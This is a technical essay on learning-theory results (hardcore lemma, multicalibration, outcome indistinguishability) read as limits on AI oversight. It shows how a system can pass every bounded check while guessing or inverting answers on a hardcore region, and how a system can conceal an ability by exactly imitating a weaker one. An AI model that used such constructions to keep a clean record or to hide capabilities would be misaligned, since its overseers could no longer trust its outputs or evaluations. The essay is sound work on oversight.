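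The weights cannot always be doubled. In the earlier example, 2% of the inputs carry a visible mark and the answer on all the others is no. Suppose instead that one in a thousand of the unmarked inputs is a yes that no test can pick out, so that h is ½ on the marked inputs and 0.001 on the others. The best rule guesses on the marked inputs and answers no on the rest, which makes δ about 0.011. The average weight is about 0.012. The hidden exceptions already have weight 0.999, so doubling would take them far past the maximum of 1, and the density stays close to δ.

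Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues solve this by dividing each weight |g − h| by the larger of h and 1 − h. This raises the weights of the marked inputs from ½ to 1 and barely changes those of the hidden exceptions. The average weight rises to about 0.022, which is 2δ.

The scaling needs two further properties of h. The first is calibration, which means that among the inputs where h equals v, a fraction v have the answer yes. On those inputs, the yes answers and the no answers then each have total weight min(v, 1 − v), so the average weight over all inputs is twice the average of min(h, 1 − h). The average of min(h, 1 − h) is also the average error of the rule that outputs yes when h is at least ½. This rule belongs to F', so its error is at least δ and the density is at least 2δ.

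Second, h has to pass the tests with the new weights included, so that no f in F correlates with the scaled residue. Recalibrating h also lowers the squared distance to the truth, so the loop can alternate between the two kinds of correction and still use on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) members of F, where ε is now the advantage allowed on the region. Casacuberta and colleagues had earlier reached density 2δ through multicalibration, a stronger condition, but by the 2025 paper's count that route needs on the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶).

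### Errors that look alike

A predictor can pass every test without being right often. The lemma holds for every g, including a random function that no small circuit can approximate. If the answer is the parity of a hundred bits and each test reads at most ninety-nine of them, the constant h = ½ passes every test exactly but gives no information about any answer.

Trevisan and colleagues compare the inputs where h is too low with those where it is too high, weighting each input by the size of its error. If h passes, every test in F has almost the same total on both groups. For a yes-or-no question, h can be too low only where the answer is yes and too high only where it is no. So a test that could separate the two kinds of error would also give some information about the answers where h errs.

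In a 2008 draft of their paper, Trevisan and colleagues put the remark more loosely, claiming that inputs on which h is wrong are indistinguishable from inputs on which it is right. Taken literally, this is false in the three-bit example, since h is exact when a = 0 and uninformative when a = 1, and every test can read a. The published version corrects the wording. An overseer may be able to tell where a simulator is unreliable, but it cannot tell the direction of any particular error.

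A more extreme simulator for the same question always gives a definite yes or no. It says b when a = 0 and the opposite of the correct answer when a = 1. This predictor also passes every test in F exactly, because for an overseer who reads only b or only c, the wrong answers are split evenly between yes and no, just as the correct ones would be. Its false yeses are 100 and 111, and its false noes are 101 and 110. Each pair contains one input with b = 0 and one with b = 1, and the same is true of c.

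This predictor is right on only half of the inputs. When it says yes, the correct answer is yes half of the time, and the same holds for no, so its answers alone are useless, even if reversed. Judge 1, a member of F, is right on 75%. Assuming that pseudorandom functions exist, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues prove that any reasonable class of tests has questions on which a predictor passes every test but its outputs are almost useless, even though some member of the class does well.

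Trevisan and colleagues show that a simulator's error is at most twice that of the best judge in F, plus a term of order ε. The reversed predictor meets this limit exactly, with an error of ½ against Judge 1's ¼. Calibration removes the factor of two. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues prove that if h passes every test and is also calibrated, answering yes when h is at least ½ does about as well as the best judge in F. The h in the table is calibrated, but the reversed predictor is not.

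### How capable the simulator has to be

If F contains all circuits of size s, the loop gives a simulator of size about s/ε², larger than any of the tests it passes. Often a much simpler one would also pass. In the three-bit example, h reads only a and b, so it is no more complex than the tests, and for the parity of a hundred bits a constant is enough. But Trevisan and colleagues show that for some questions no simulator much simpler than the tests will pass.

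The example uses a family of hash functions, which have short formulas but outputs that look random. The family is t-wise independent, meaning that a randomly chosen member's outputs on any t different inputs behave exactly like t independent coin flips. Let t be a little larger than s. For any one predictor of size s, the chance that its correlation with a random member exceeds 0.1 is so small that the sum of these chances over all predictors of size s is below 1. Hence some member g has a correlation of at most 0.1 with every predictor of size s.

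A circuit of size about n × s, ignoring logarithms, can still compute this g, for instance by evaluating a polynomial. If F contains all circuits of that size, then g is itself one of the tests. Its correlation with the truth is 1 and its correlation with any predictor of size s is at most 0.1, so it distinguishes every such predictor from the truth.

This proves only that a simulator cannot be much simpler than the tests. The claim that it must be more complex rests on a later result, which Dwork and Tankala review. Any simulator that uses members of F only as black boxes must query them on the order of 1/ε² times, or on the order of a hundred times when ε = 0.1.

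By analogy, a system far less capable than its overseer cannot be relied on to pass every check, because the overseer can work out some answers that the system cannot. A clean record is therefore some evidence that the system is roughly as capable as the overseer. But a system that exceeds the overseer by a moderate factor can have a clean record on any question, including those whose answers are far beyond it, because it only needs enough ability to match the overseer's checks.

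Even the need for comparable ability depends on whether the question or the simulator's size is fixed first. In the hash-function example, the simulator's size is fixed first, and the hard question is then chosen to defeat simulators of that size. Dwork and Tankala fix the question first. They run the same loop, but after each round they let the tests grow to any chosen power of the simulator's current size. Each failed test still lowers the squared distance by at least ¾ε², so the loop stops within 1/(3ε²) rounds, however large the tests become. The final h passes tests far more complex than itself.

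Such an h is called a supersimulator. One exists for every question, though its size depends on the question, and even an overseer with vastly more resources than the system would find nothing wrong. But the guarantee is very weak in practice. For inputs of n bits, a tolerance of 0.1 and tests as large as the hundredth power of the simulator's size, the theorem shows only that a suitable size lies somewhere between n and n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰.

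## Which no-signal regions an overseer can recognise

If a reviewer misjudges one case in ten and no committee of reviewers does better, the hardcore lemma implies that there is a region of about a fifth of the cases on which every reviewer working alone is close to guessing. The lemma does not show whether a reviewer can tell that a particular case lies in that region. In the three-bit example, the bit a identifies the region, but other questions have no such label. Multicalibration, a condition that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair across many groups of people, helps separate the regions an overseer can recognise from those it can't.

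### Three conditions on a predictor

The simulator h is multiaccurate, so it is right on average under every test in F, and it can be calibrated as well, so that its values match the actual shares of yes answers. Calibration alone is easy to satisfy, because a predictor that gives the overall share of yes answers for every input is calibrated and says nothing about any of them. Multicalibration applies the tests separately at each value of h. For every f in F and every value v that h takes,

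average of f(x) × (g(x) − v) over the inputs with h(x) = v lies between −ε and ε

A predictor can be calibrated and multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. Suppose the overseer in the three-bit example may read only one bit of its choice from each input, so F contains every function of a single bit. Let h be ¾ when b = 1 and ¼ when b = 0.

| Value of h | Inputs with a = 0 | Inputs with a = 1 | Share of yes overall |
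|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ (b = 1) | both yes | one yes, one no | ¾ |
| ¼ (b = 0) | both no | one yes, one no | ¼ |

The last column shows that h is calibrated. It is also multiaccurate, since for each value of a, half of the answers are yes and h averages ½, and the same holds for c. But among the inputs where h is ¾, the answer is always yes when a = 0 and yes half the time when a = 1, so a test that uses the value of a detects a difference.

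### A partition into biased coins

Grouping inputs by the value of h divides them into pieces. Casacuberta and colleagues state the main theorem on multicalibration in terms of such pieces. For any truth g, however complicated, the inputs can be divided into about 1/ε pieces so that, within each piece, no test in F has a correlation above ε with g − v, where v is the share of yes answers in that piece. The tests in F can therefore barely distinguish the answers in a piece from flips of one coin that lands yes with probability v.

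The theorem exempts pieces that hold less than a chosen share γ of the inputs. If the number of pieces were unlimited, every piece could be small enough to be exempt. With ε = 0.05 there are about 20 pieces, ignoring constants, so if γ is 0.05%, the exempt pieces together hold at most about 1% of the inputs.

The partition membership function is fairly simple. It takes an input and returns the number of the piece that contains it. It combines poly(1/ε) members of F, so it belongs to F' and usually not to F.

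The algorithm that builds the partition resembles the loop that builds the simulator. It looks for a test that still finds signal inside some piece, corrects h there, and regroups the inputs by their new values of h, rounded to a grid. Regrouping merges pieces that have reached the same rounded value, which keeps the number of pieces near 1/ε. In 2008, Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a version of the hardcore lemma with a partition, but they split pieces without merging them, and the complexity of their partition was exponential in 1/ε.

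One partition of the three-bit example is multicalibrated both for the overseer who reads one bit and for the overseer who reads bit a and one other bit. Its pieces are a = 0 and b = 0, where v is 0; a = 0 and b = 1, where v is 1; and a = 1, where v is ½.

### A hardcore subset in every piece

Casacuberta and colleagues use the partition to prove a local version of the hardcore lemma that, unlike Impagliazzo's, assumes nothing about how hard the question is. Every piece above the minimum size contains a hardcore distribution with density 2 min(v, 1 − v) inside the piece. No judge in F is right more than ½ + ε/(2v(1 − v)) of the time on that distribution.

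Take a piece of 1,000 inputs with v = 0.9, so that 900 answers are yes and 100 are no. Keep all 100 inputs with the answer no and add 100 of the others, chosen at random. The result is a balanced subset of 200 inputs, which is the promised density of 0.2. Judges in F do badly on it because of an identity that holds for any test f on the piece:

average of f × (g − v) = v(1 − v) × (average of f on the yes inputs − average of f on the no inputs)

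Multicalibration keeps the left side within ε of zero. With ε = 0.01, the two averages on the right can therefore differ by at most 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. If a test flags half of the yes inputs, it flags between 39% and 61% of the no inputs. A judge's accuracy on a balanced subset is at most one half plus half of that maximum difference, or about 55.6%.

The weighted version needs no random choice. It gives each no input probability 1/200 and each yes input probability 1/1,800, so each kind has total probability ½. For an ordinary set, the randomly chosen yes inputs must look typical on every test at once, which takes many more inputs than the 1,000 used here to keep the arithmetic simple. Under Casacuberta and colleagues' condition, a billion inputs suffice for about 10²⁷ tests at these values of v and ε, while 1,000 inputs are too few for even two tests.

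Since the lemma covers easy questions too, some of its subsets are empty or meaningless. A piece with v = 1 has a hardcore subset of density zero. At v = 0.99 with ε = 0.01, the limit on the judges' accuracy is above 100% and so has no effect. The partition needs a tolerance well below 0.01 to be informative about errors that occur once in a hundred cases.

Combining the local subsets gives the usual lemma. If the question is δ-hard for F', the subsets together have density at least 2δ, by the same argument as for a calibrated h.

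### When the overseer can flag its blindness

When v is near ½, the density 2 min(v, 1 − v) is near 1, so the hardcore subset is essentially the whole piece. An overseer that can compute the membership function knows when an input falls in such a piece, and can then decline to answer or pass the case to someone more capable. Computing the function takes somewhat more than F, since it combines many tests, but much less than answering the question. In the three-bit example, the overseer needs to read a.

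When v is 0.9, the overseer can still identify the piece, but it can't identify the 200 inputs within it. Suppose some test in F output 1 on exactly those 200 inputs and 0 on the other 800. Half of the 200 answers are yes, compared with 90% in the whole piece, so

average of f × (g − v) = 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.08

A partition with a tolerance of 0.01 rules out a correlation of that size, so F contains no such test. More generally, if a test in F marks a share s of the piece and a fraction r of the marked answers are yes, then s × (r − v) must lie within ε of zero. Any 200 inputs that a test in F marks in this piece therefore include between 10 and 30 of the no answers. A random choice of 200 would include about 20, and the hardcore subset includes all 100.

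The argument covers only single members of F, so two reviewers who pooled their findings might still be able to identify the subset. Knowing which piece an input belongs to doesn't help, because the membership function has the same value throughout the piece.

Two questions can thus have the same error rate and equally large hardcore regions, for example when ε = 0.01, and still leave the overseer in very different positions.

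| | All inputs in one piece with v = 0.9 | 20% of inputs in a piece with v = ½, the rest in pieces with v = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of giving the common answer in each piece | 90% | 90% |
| Total density of the hardcore subsets | 20% | 20% |
| Can the overseer mark the hardcore subset? | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of the same rule after declining 20% of the inputs | About 91% at best | 100% |

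This is the difference between the two reviewers at the start, who both misjudge one answer in ten. One makes all its mistakes in a piece with v = ½, so it can avoid every error by declining that fifth of the cases. The other can honestly report only 90% confidence in every verdict, though a more capable judge might see an obvious pattern in its errors.

The overseer can still pass the whole piece to a stronger judge, but the judge must review more cases per error as v rises. It finds one error for every two cases at v = ½, one for every ten at v = 0.9, and one for every hundred at v = 0.99. Tests in F can improve on these rates only slightly.

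The three-bit example also shows how an overseer can move from one position to the other. If it can read only b, its partition has two pieces, b = 0 with v = ¼ and b = 1 with v = ¾. Each has four inputs and a hardcore subset of two, one with each answer. In the piece b = 1, the subset could be 110 and 111, which both have a = 1, or 010 and 111. The overseer cannot distinguish these inputs, so either choice satisfies the lemma. In each piece, the one input with the rarer answer always belongs to the subset, but the other three are interchangeable. If the overseer learns to read a as well as b, its best accuracy stays at 75%, but it can mark the inputs on which it is guessing.

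A multicalibrated partition reveals a no-signal region whenever a test in F marks it. If the region's answers are evenly split within every piece, the region can cover at most a share ε/|v − ½| of any piece above the minimum size. With ε = 0.01, that is 2.5% of a piece with v = 0.9. Nearly all of the region must therefore lie in pieces where v is close to ½, apart from any part in pieces too small for the bound to apply.

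### What the cheaper predictor gives up

Multicalibration requires a lot of computation because h has to pass the tests even at values it rarely takes. Correcting h on a piece that holds 1% of the inputs reduces the squared distance to the truth by only about 1% as much as making the same correction everywhere. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues therefore ask which of multicalibration's guarantees still hold if h is only multiaccurate and calibrated overall (calibrated multiaccuracy).

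For the ordinary hardcore lemma, the scaled weights described earlier still give density 2δ, and they need far fewer calls to F than the route through multicalibration. For an advantage of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, they need a million calls, compared with 10²⁴ for multicalibration. The multicalibration count, 1/(ε¹²δ⁶), has such large exponents because the particular algorithm used takes about 1/τ⁶ calls to reach a tolerance τ, and joining the local subsets into one region requires τ to be about ε²δ.

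Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues report that the 2024 paper's count for the route through multicalibration, 1/(ε²δ²), appears to be wrong, and their count corrects it. They also found a gap in how that paper combined the local subsets. It chose a piece with probability proportional to its size, then drew an input from that piece's hardcore distribution. In the earlier example, 2% of the inputs are marked and have v = ½, and the other 98% have v = 0.001. Choosing by size would put 98% of the probability on the unmarked piece's hardcore distribution, which is concentrated on a few rare exceptions. The combined distribution would have a density of about 0.002 instead of 0.022. Taking the union of the local sets avoids the problem, and so do the scaled weights.

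The computation required also depends on how the tolerance applies to the pieces. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) states the partition theorem with a limit on the total error across all pieces, weighted by their size. For yes-or-no questions, a partition into about 1/ε pieces then takes about 1/ε² times as much computation as a single test, plus a term that doesn't depend on the tests. But a total of 0.01 permits an error as large as 1 inside a piece that holds 1% of the inputs, so an overseer interested in small pieces has to set the limit much lower. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of possible answers, from about 1/ε³ for four answers to 1/ε¹⁵ for sixteen. At ε = 0.1, that is about a thousand pieces for four answers and 10¹⁵ for sixteen.

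Calibrated multiaccuracy does not give the local lemma, which seems to need full multicalibration, according to Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues. For example, the predictor in the first table, where h is ¾ or ¼, has scaled weights of 1 for the inputs 101 and 111 and ⅓ for the other six. These weights average ½, the best possible density, and under them no test that reads a single bit correlates with the truth. But a third of the total weight falls on inputs with a = 0, where reading a and then b gives the answer with certainty. Although this is a valid hardcore distribution for the one-bit overseer, it mixes cases on which the overseer could learn to be certain with cases on which it can only guess, which the multicalibrated partition keeps separate.

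Calibrated multiaccuracy is nevertheless enough for some decisions. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves it equivalent to a condition on the losses a person would incur by following a judge in F or by acting on h's prediction. Under this condition, the average difference between the two losses is the same, up to a small error, whether the outcomes are real or drawn at random from h. So the person can estimate from the predictions alone how much they would gain by switching from the judge to h.

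Finding either kind of predictor takes examples with known correct answers. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that, if the class of tests is not too large, multicalibration with error ε takes about 1/ε³ examples and calibrated multiaccuracy about 1/ε^2.5, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01, that is about a million examples for multicalibration and 100,000 for calibrated multiaccuracy. The smaller number applies only if the predictor may randomise, for example by rounding a score up or down at random so that its average stays the same. A predictor that always gives the same prediction for the same input takes about 1/ε^2.67 examples, or roughly 215,000, and their method for finding one may take exponential time.

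These savings disappear once the logarithm of the number of tests reaches about 1/ε, where all three counts coincide. With ε = 0.01 this happens at about 10⁴³ tests, fewer than 150 bits can describe. An organisation that models its reviewers as a class this large would therefore need on the order of a million cases with ground truth to reach that tolerance by either route.

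## How systems that differ can share a perfect record

An overseer usually encounters a no-signal region when it grades answers from a more capable system. Its grades there can be the same for systems that behave in opposite ways. For example, three systems might all answer correctly outside a hardcore set, while on the set one also answers correctly, another flips a coin, and the third always gives the opposite of the correct answer.

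### Correct, random and inverted answers

In the three-bit example, the hardcore set is the four inputs with a = 1. Two checkers each read one bit besides a. Checker 1 accepts an answer if it equals b. Checker 2 accepts any answer when c = 1 and only "no" (0) when c = 0.

| Input (a, b, c) | Correct answer | Inverted answer | Checker 1 accepts | Checker 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | correct only | correct only |
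| 101 | 1 | 0 | inverted only | both |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | correct only | inverted only |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | inverted only | both |

Checker 1 accepts half of the correct answers and half of the inverted ones. Checker 2 accepts three quarters of each. Accepting answers at random, with probability one half or three quarters, would give the same rates on average.

The general proof starts from the earlier result that a checker's average score for correct answers exceeds its average score for coin flips by half the correlation between the score difference s(x, 1) − s(x, 0) and the truth. On every input, the correct system gives one of the two possible answers and the inverting system gives the other, so a coin flip's expected score is the average of their two scores. The coin-flipping system's average score is therefore exactly halfway between theirs.

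The correct system's average score on the set therefore exceeds the inverting system's by the whole correlation. Suppose F contains the score difference and its opposite, and no member of F is right more than ½ + γ of the time on the set. The correlation then lies between −2γ and 2γ. So the checker's average scores on the set differ by at most γ between the correct system and the coin, and by at most 2γ between the correct and inverting systems. With γ = 0.01 and scores out of 100, these limits are one point and two points. The systems agree on all other inputs, so if the set has density 0.02, a two-point gap on it becomes a gap of 0.04 points averaged over all inputs.

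Some systems get a different score. A system that answers b on all four inputs is right on only two, yet Checker 1 accepts all four answers, twice as many as it accepts from the correct system. An organisation that chose the highest-scoring system would choose one that repeats the checker's guesses. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that when a test compares a model with reality, scoring higher than reality does may be worse. On a region it can recognise, the overseer can estimate what correct answers would score, without ground truth, by grading coin flips. This estimate would expose the system that answers b, but it would not separate the correct, random and inverting systems.

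### Grading many answers together

An overseer may also look for patterns across a batch of m answers. Suppose a test accepts a batch of correct answers more often than a batch of coin flips, by a margin η. Replacing the correct answers with coin flips one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by η in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by η/m or more. Fixing the other m − 1 questions and answers at values that preserve this drop gives a test of a single answer that separates correct answers from coin flips by at least η/m. If F contains that test, η/m is at most γ, so η is at most mγ.

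With γ = 0.001, the margin is at most one percentage point for ten answers and ten points for a hundred. For a thousand answers the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. If the overseer simply adds up scores, the margin grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of m, as in ordinary sampling statistics. When the advantage is exactly zero, as in the three-bit example, the overseer learns nothing from a batch of independent inputs of any size, provided it reads only a and one other bit of each input.

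Dwork, Kim and colleagues prove the same relation for predictors. A predictor that passes every single-answer test to within ε/m also passes every m-answer test of the same size to within ε. The argument needs tests with m − 1 questions and their answers built in. Building these into circuits doesn't make them larger, because the questions and answers are constants. The equivalent for a human reviewer is a file of up to 99 solved cases, so the limit applies only to reviewers who are still near chance when they can consult such a file.

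### What a perfect record guarantees

A system has a perfect record if every test in F gives the system's answers an average score within ε of the average it would give correct answers. Such a system is multiaccurate.

A system with a perfect record must be right almost always on any region where some member of F can work out the answer. Let f be the test that outputs 1 on the region when the answer is yes, −1 on the region when it is no, and 0 elsewhere. On the region, f × (g − u), where u is the system's answer, equals 1 when the system is wrong and 0 when it is right. Its average is therefore the share of all inputs that are in the region and that the system gets wrong, and this share must be below ε for a system with a perfect record. In the three-bit example, a system with an exactly perfect record makes no mistakes when a = 0.

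Where the members of F give only partial information about the answer, a system with a perfect record can still make errors, but only a limited number. Take the earlier piece of 1,000 inputs, where the correct answer is yes for 900 and no for 100, and suppose the overseer also checks that the system answers yes about 90% of the time. At most 100 of the system's yeses can be wrong, because only 100 inputs have the answer no. To keep its total near 900, the system must give about as many wrong noes as wrong yeses, so it makes at most about 200 errors.

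A system can reach that limit by inverting its answers on the hardcore subset of 200 inputs. It is then wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as always answering yes would be, but its record is perfect to within a tolerance of about 0.011. In a piece where a share v of the answers are yes, a system with a perfect record can have an error rate anywhere from 0 to about 2 min(v, 1 − v), which is the density of the hardcore subset.

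### Acting on a multicalibrated predictor

An overseer can act on its own predictor h instead of trusting the system's answers. Often the same prediction has to inform several decisions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an infectious disease, where the probability that someone is infected bears on whether they should go for a walk and whether they should go to work in a nursing home. The harm from a mistake is very different in the two cases.

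A loss function measures how bad each action is for each outcome. An omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class of rules F is a single predictor that does almost as well as the best rule in F under every loss in the family, even though the best rule may change with the loss. The user only has to take the action that would be best if the prediction were the true probability.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for F is an omnipredictor for every loss that is convex in the action and does not change too sharply with it. The argument works inside one piece of the partition, where a share v of the outcomes are yes:

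1. A rule in F may take different actions across the piece. Because the loss is convex, replacing these actions by their average among the yes cases and their average among the no cases cannot raise the loss.
2. Multicalibration makes those two averages nearly equal, so replacing both by the rule's overall average in the piece raises the loss only slightly.
3. The rule is now a single fixed action, and no fixed action is better than the one that is best for probability v. The user of h takes exactly that action.

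The guarantee extends to weighted sums of rules in F, but not to rules that apply a threshold. In the three-bit example, the multicalibrated h is b when a = 0 and ½ when a = 1, and acting on h gives the right answer 75% of the time. The best vote, which applies a threshold to a sum of judgments, is right on seven of the eight inputs.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail for losses that are not convex. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that covers such losses and needs only a predictor that is multiaccurate and calibrated. The following identity explains how this is possible. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from action t when the outcome is y. For any rule c,

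average loss of c on real outcomes − average loss of c on outcomes drawn from h = average of (g − h) × (ℓ(1, c) − ℓ(0, c))

If the last factor is one of the tests that h passes, the right side is close to zero. Calibration ensures that the loss from acting on h is also about the same on real outcomes as on drawn ones. On drawn outcomes h gives the true probabilities, so acting on it is at least as good as following c. Together, these facts give omniprediction without convexity, but the tests must now include the loss differences for every rule and every loss of interest.

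### The gain and the harm outside the guarantee

Suppose a company has 1,000 software changes in a piece with v = ½. Half of them are safe, and half contain a fault that nobody in F can find. Deploying a safe change earns 100, deploying a faulty one costs 150, and rejecting a change earns nothing. Deployment pays on average only if the probability that a change is safe exceeds 0.6, so a company that acts on the prediction ½ rejects everything. If a fault costs only 50, the threshold falls to ⅓, and the company deploys everything on the same prediction.

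| How the company decides | Total if a fault costs 150 | Total if a fault costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the prediction ½ | 0 | 25,000 |
| Use the best rule in F, with ε = 0.01 | at most 2,000 | at most 26,000 |
| Follow the correct system | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Follow the coin-flipping system, on average | −12,500 | 12,500 |
| Follow the inverting system | −75,000 | −25,000 |

The second row follows from the tolerance. A rule in F could at best pick out 20 changes that are all safe, since 0.02 × (1 − ½) = 0.01, and deploying them earns 2,000. When a fault costs 50, such a rule could at best leave out 20 changes that are all faulty, which saves 1,000.

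Omniprediction limits the difference between the first two rows, but not between them and the other three. If the company acts on h when a fault costs 150, it gives up the 50,000 it would earn by following the correct system and avoids the 75,000 it would lose by following the inverting one. The three systems' records do not show which one the company has, so the company cannot use them to decide whether to follow its system. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that the true probabilities are an omnipredictor for every loss and against every rule, but they note that learning those probabilities from samples is impossible in general.

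The company can also tell systems with the same record apart by what happens after it deploys their changes. If faults show up within days, the first few deployments will expose the inverting system. But if they take years to appear, the company may deploy all 500 faulty changes before it discovers a fault.

### How access changes what an overseer can detect

Dwork, Kim and colleagues study a setting where outcomes do eventually become known. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw using the predicted probability. The program is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given class gives noticeably different results for real outcomes and drawn ones.

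In one of their cases, half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die. No efficient observer can tell the two groups apart, so a program that predicts ½ for everyone passes.

How much the board can detect depends on its access to the program. The last column of the table gives a program size that is enough to pass all tests of size s to within ε, however complicated reality is.

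| Access to the program | What the board can use | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The file and one outcome | About s/ε² |
| Its prediction | The same, plus the prediction for that patient | About s/ε² |
| Queries | The program's prediction for any patient the board chooses, up to q queries | About s × q^(1/ε²), up to a constant in the exponent |
| Code | The whole program | Doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

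Without access to the system's prediction, passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy, up to small changes in the class of tests and the tolerance. With access, it is equivalent to multicalibration. The inverting system from the three-bit example shows the difference. Without access, the board sees an input with either the real answer or the system's answer, and no test in F distinguishes the two. With access, the board sees the system's answer beside the outcome. For inputs with a = 1, the real outcome always contradicts the system's answer, while an outcome drawn from the system always matches it. The simulator h, which predicts ½ on those inputs, still passes with access.

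Queries help because answers to different questions can depend on each other. Dwork, Kim and colleagues use the problem of counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each clique of k points that contains a particular point consists of that point and a clique of k − 1 points among its neighbours. The board can therefore check the program's answer for cliques of one size against its answers for the next smaller size, and repeat this down to a size that it can count itself. Each check takes little computation, but if counting large cliques is as hard as complexity theorists believe, only a program that can count them will pass all the checks.

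The board has to choose its queries after seeing the case. If it queries the program beforehand and keeps only a short note, a test from a larger class that sees only the prediction can detect as much as the board can. Dwork, Kim and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk predictions for courts should at least be able to query the algorithm.

For every reality and every class of efficient tests, some program passes even when the board reads its code, but its probabilities can be far from the true ones. The program may be impractically large, like the supersimulators described earlier. Cryptographers can also deliberately construct functions whose differences no efficient test detects.

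New information about each case can also reveal flaws in a program that used to pass. A board that starts receiving results from a new blood test may find that they separate patients who looked alike in the old files. Dwork, Kim and colleagues describe updating the program each time this happens. Only a limited number of these updates can be large, because each one moves the program's predictions closer to the truth.

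### A floor on what a system distinguishes, and no ceiling

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, studies whether an evaluator can show that a system lacks an ability, rather than whether its answers are right. Mahran represents each agent by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that an agent can't tell apart fall into one cell, and the agent has to respond the same way to every input in a cell.

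In one of Mahran's examples, each input is a worked solution with a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, which gives 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the inputs into ten cells. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from that input.

A system that reads both the answer and the reasoning can pass by replying to every input with a valid solution that has the same final answer. Its replies are then identical to those of a system that cannot read the reasoning. But a system that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply for both answers, so it fails on one of them. Passing therefore proves that a system distinguishes at least the ten final answers, but it does not show whether the system also reads the reasoning.

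In the example, treating failure as a sign of concealment would flag the system that misreads 8 and clear the one that is hiding its ability to read the reasoning. Adding a second evaluator that reads only the reasoning would help, because the two evaluators together can separate all 20 inputs. If the concealing system kept ignoring the reasoning, it would fail on every flawed solution, just like a system that really can't read the reasoning. More generally, Mahran proves that when a system exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell them apart, however sharp it is.

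Mahran's indistinguishability is exact, and it concerns pairs of inputs. The indistinguishability in the hardcore lemma is approximate and concerns averages over many inputs. This leads to three differences:

- Exact imitation survives any number of questions, including questions that depend on earlier replies. The approximate kind weakens as the batch grows, by up to a factor of m.
- An evaluator that reads every bit of an input can tell any two inputs apart, so Mahran's theory places no limit on what it perceives. It can still have a hardcore set, because it may be unable to compute the answer from what it sees.
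- Inputs in one of Mahran's cells look identical to the evaluator, but it may still know that 90% of them have the answer yes. In terms of F, that is a substantial signal.

In the three-bit example, an evaluator that reads only a and b puts 100 and 101 in the same cell, although their correct answers differ, so both theories give the same blind spot. Combining two evaluators in Mahran's sense means pooling everything they perceive, as the two judges did when they told each other b and c.

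Mahran's results depend on strong assumptions. Replies must depend only on the current input, which includes any random seed. The evaluator must test every input, which Mahran acknowledges is infeasible, and each of its cells must contain some reply the system can give. Unless the system is cooperating, which includes knowing how the evaluator perceives inputs, a failure does not prove that it cannot make a distinction. The imitation theorem shows that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a real system could find or compute it. If replies are random from one trial to the next, a system that cannot tell two inputs apart passes on both with probability at most ¼, or at most 4^(−m) when the evaluator tests each input m times. Mahran leaves open what happens when perception is a matter of degree.

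The paper is an October 2026 preprint, and Mahran presents its experimental predictions as tests still to be done. The theory also has a limitation that matters for language models. A system that can copy its input word for word separates every input from every other, so it passes the echo test whatever it understands, and the pass is no evidence that any of its answers are correct.

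## What spot checks can and cannot detect

Few organisations can examine every answer a system gives them. Most do a spot check, which means they examine a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. What they can learn from the sample depends on how they decide whether an answer is right.

Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and 200 of them (2%) form a hardcore set for the overseer. The system answers the other 9,800 correctly and guesses on these 200. About 100 of its answers are then wrong, so its true error rate is about 1%.

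### Checks against ground truth

If the organisation can obtain ground truth for any question it picks, perhaps by running an expensive experiment, each random check finds an error with probability 1%. With 500 checks it finds five errors on average, and the probability that it finds none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This holds even though the errors lie in a hardcore set, because the checks don't rely on the overseer's judgment.

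A sample without errors also puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the error rate is p, all n checks come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn). This drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3, so after n clean checks the organisation can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 500 checks the limit is 0.6%, whether the system gave 10,000 answers or ten million. Lowering the limit to one error in 10,000 answers requires 30,000 clean checks.

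An overseer that can recognise the hardcore set does better by sampling from it. Half of the answers in the set are wrong, so ten checks have only about a 0.1% chance of missing every error.

Published science has had a roughly similar check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers picked at random from *Science* and could reproduce the findings of only 26%. A result that nobody can reproduce may still be true, but all of these papers had passed peer review.

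### Checks against the overseer's own judgment

Without ground truth, the checkers have to rely on their own verdicts. Assume that they are right about every answer outside the hardcore set. Inside it, their verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers, but a strict checker might reject half of the answers while a lenient one might approve everything it cannot fault. The table gives the average error rate each would report for the correct, guessing and inverting systems.

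| System | True error rate | Strict overseer's report | Lenient overseer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Guesses on the hardcore set | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Inverts its answers on the hardcore set | 2% | 1% | 0% |

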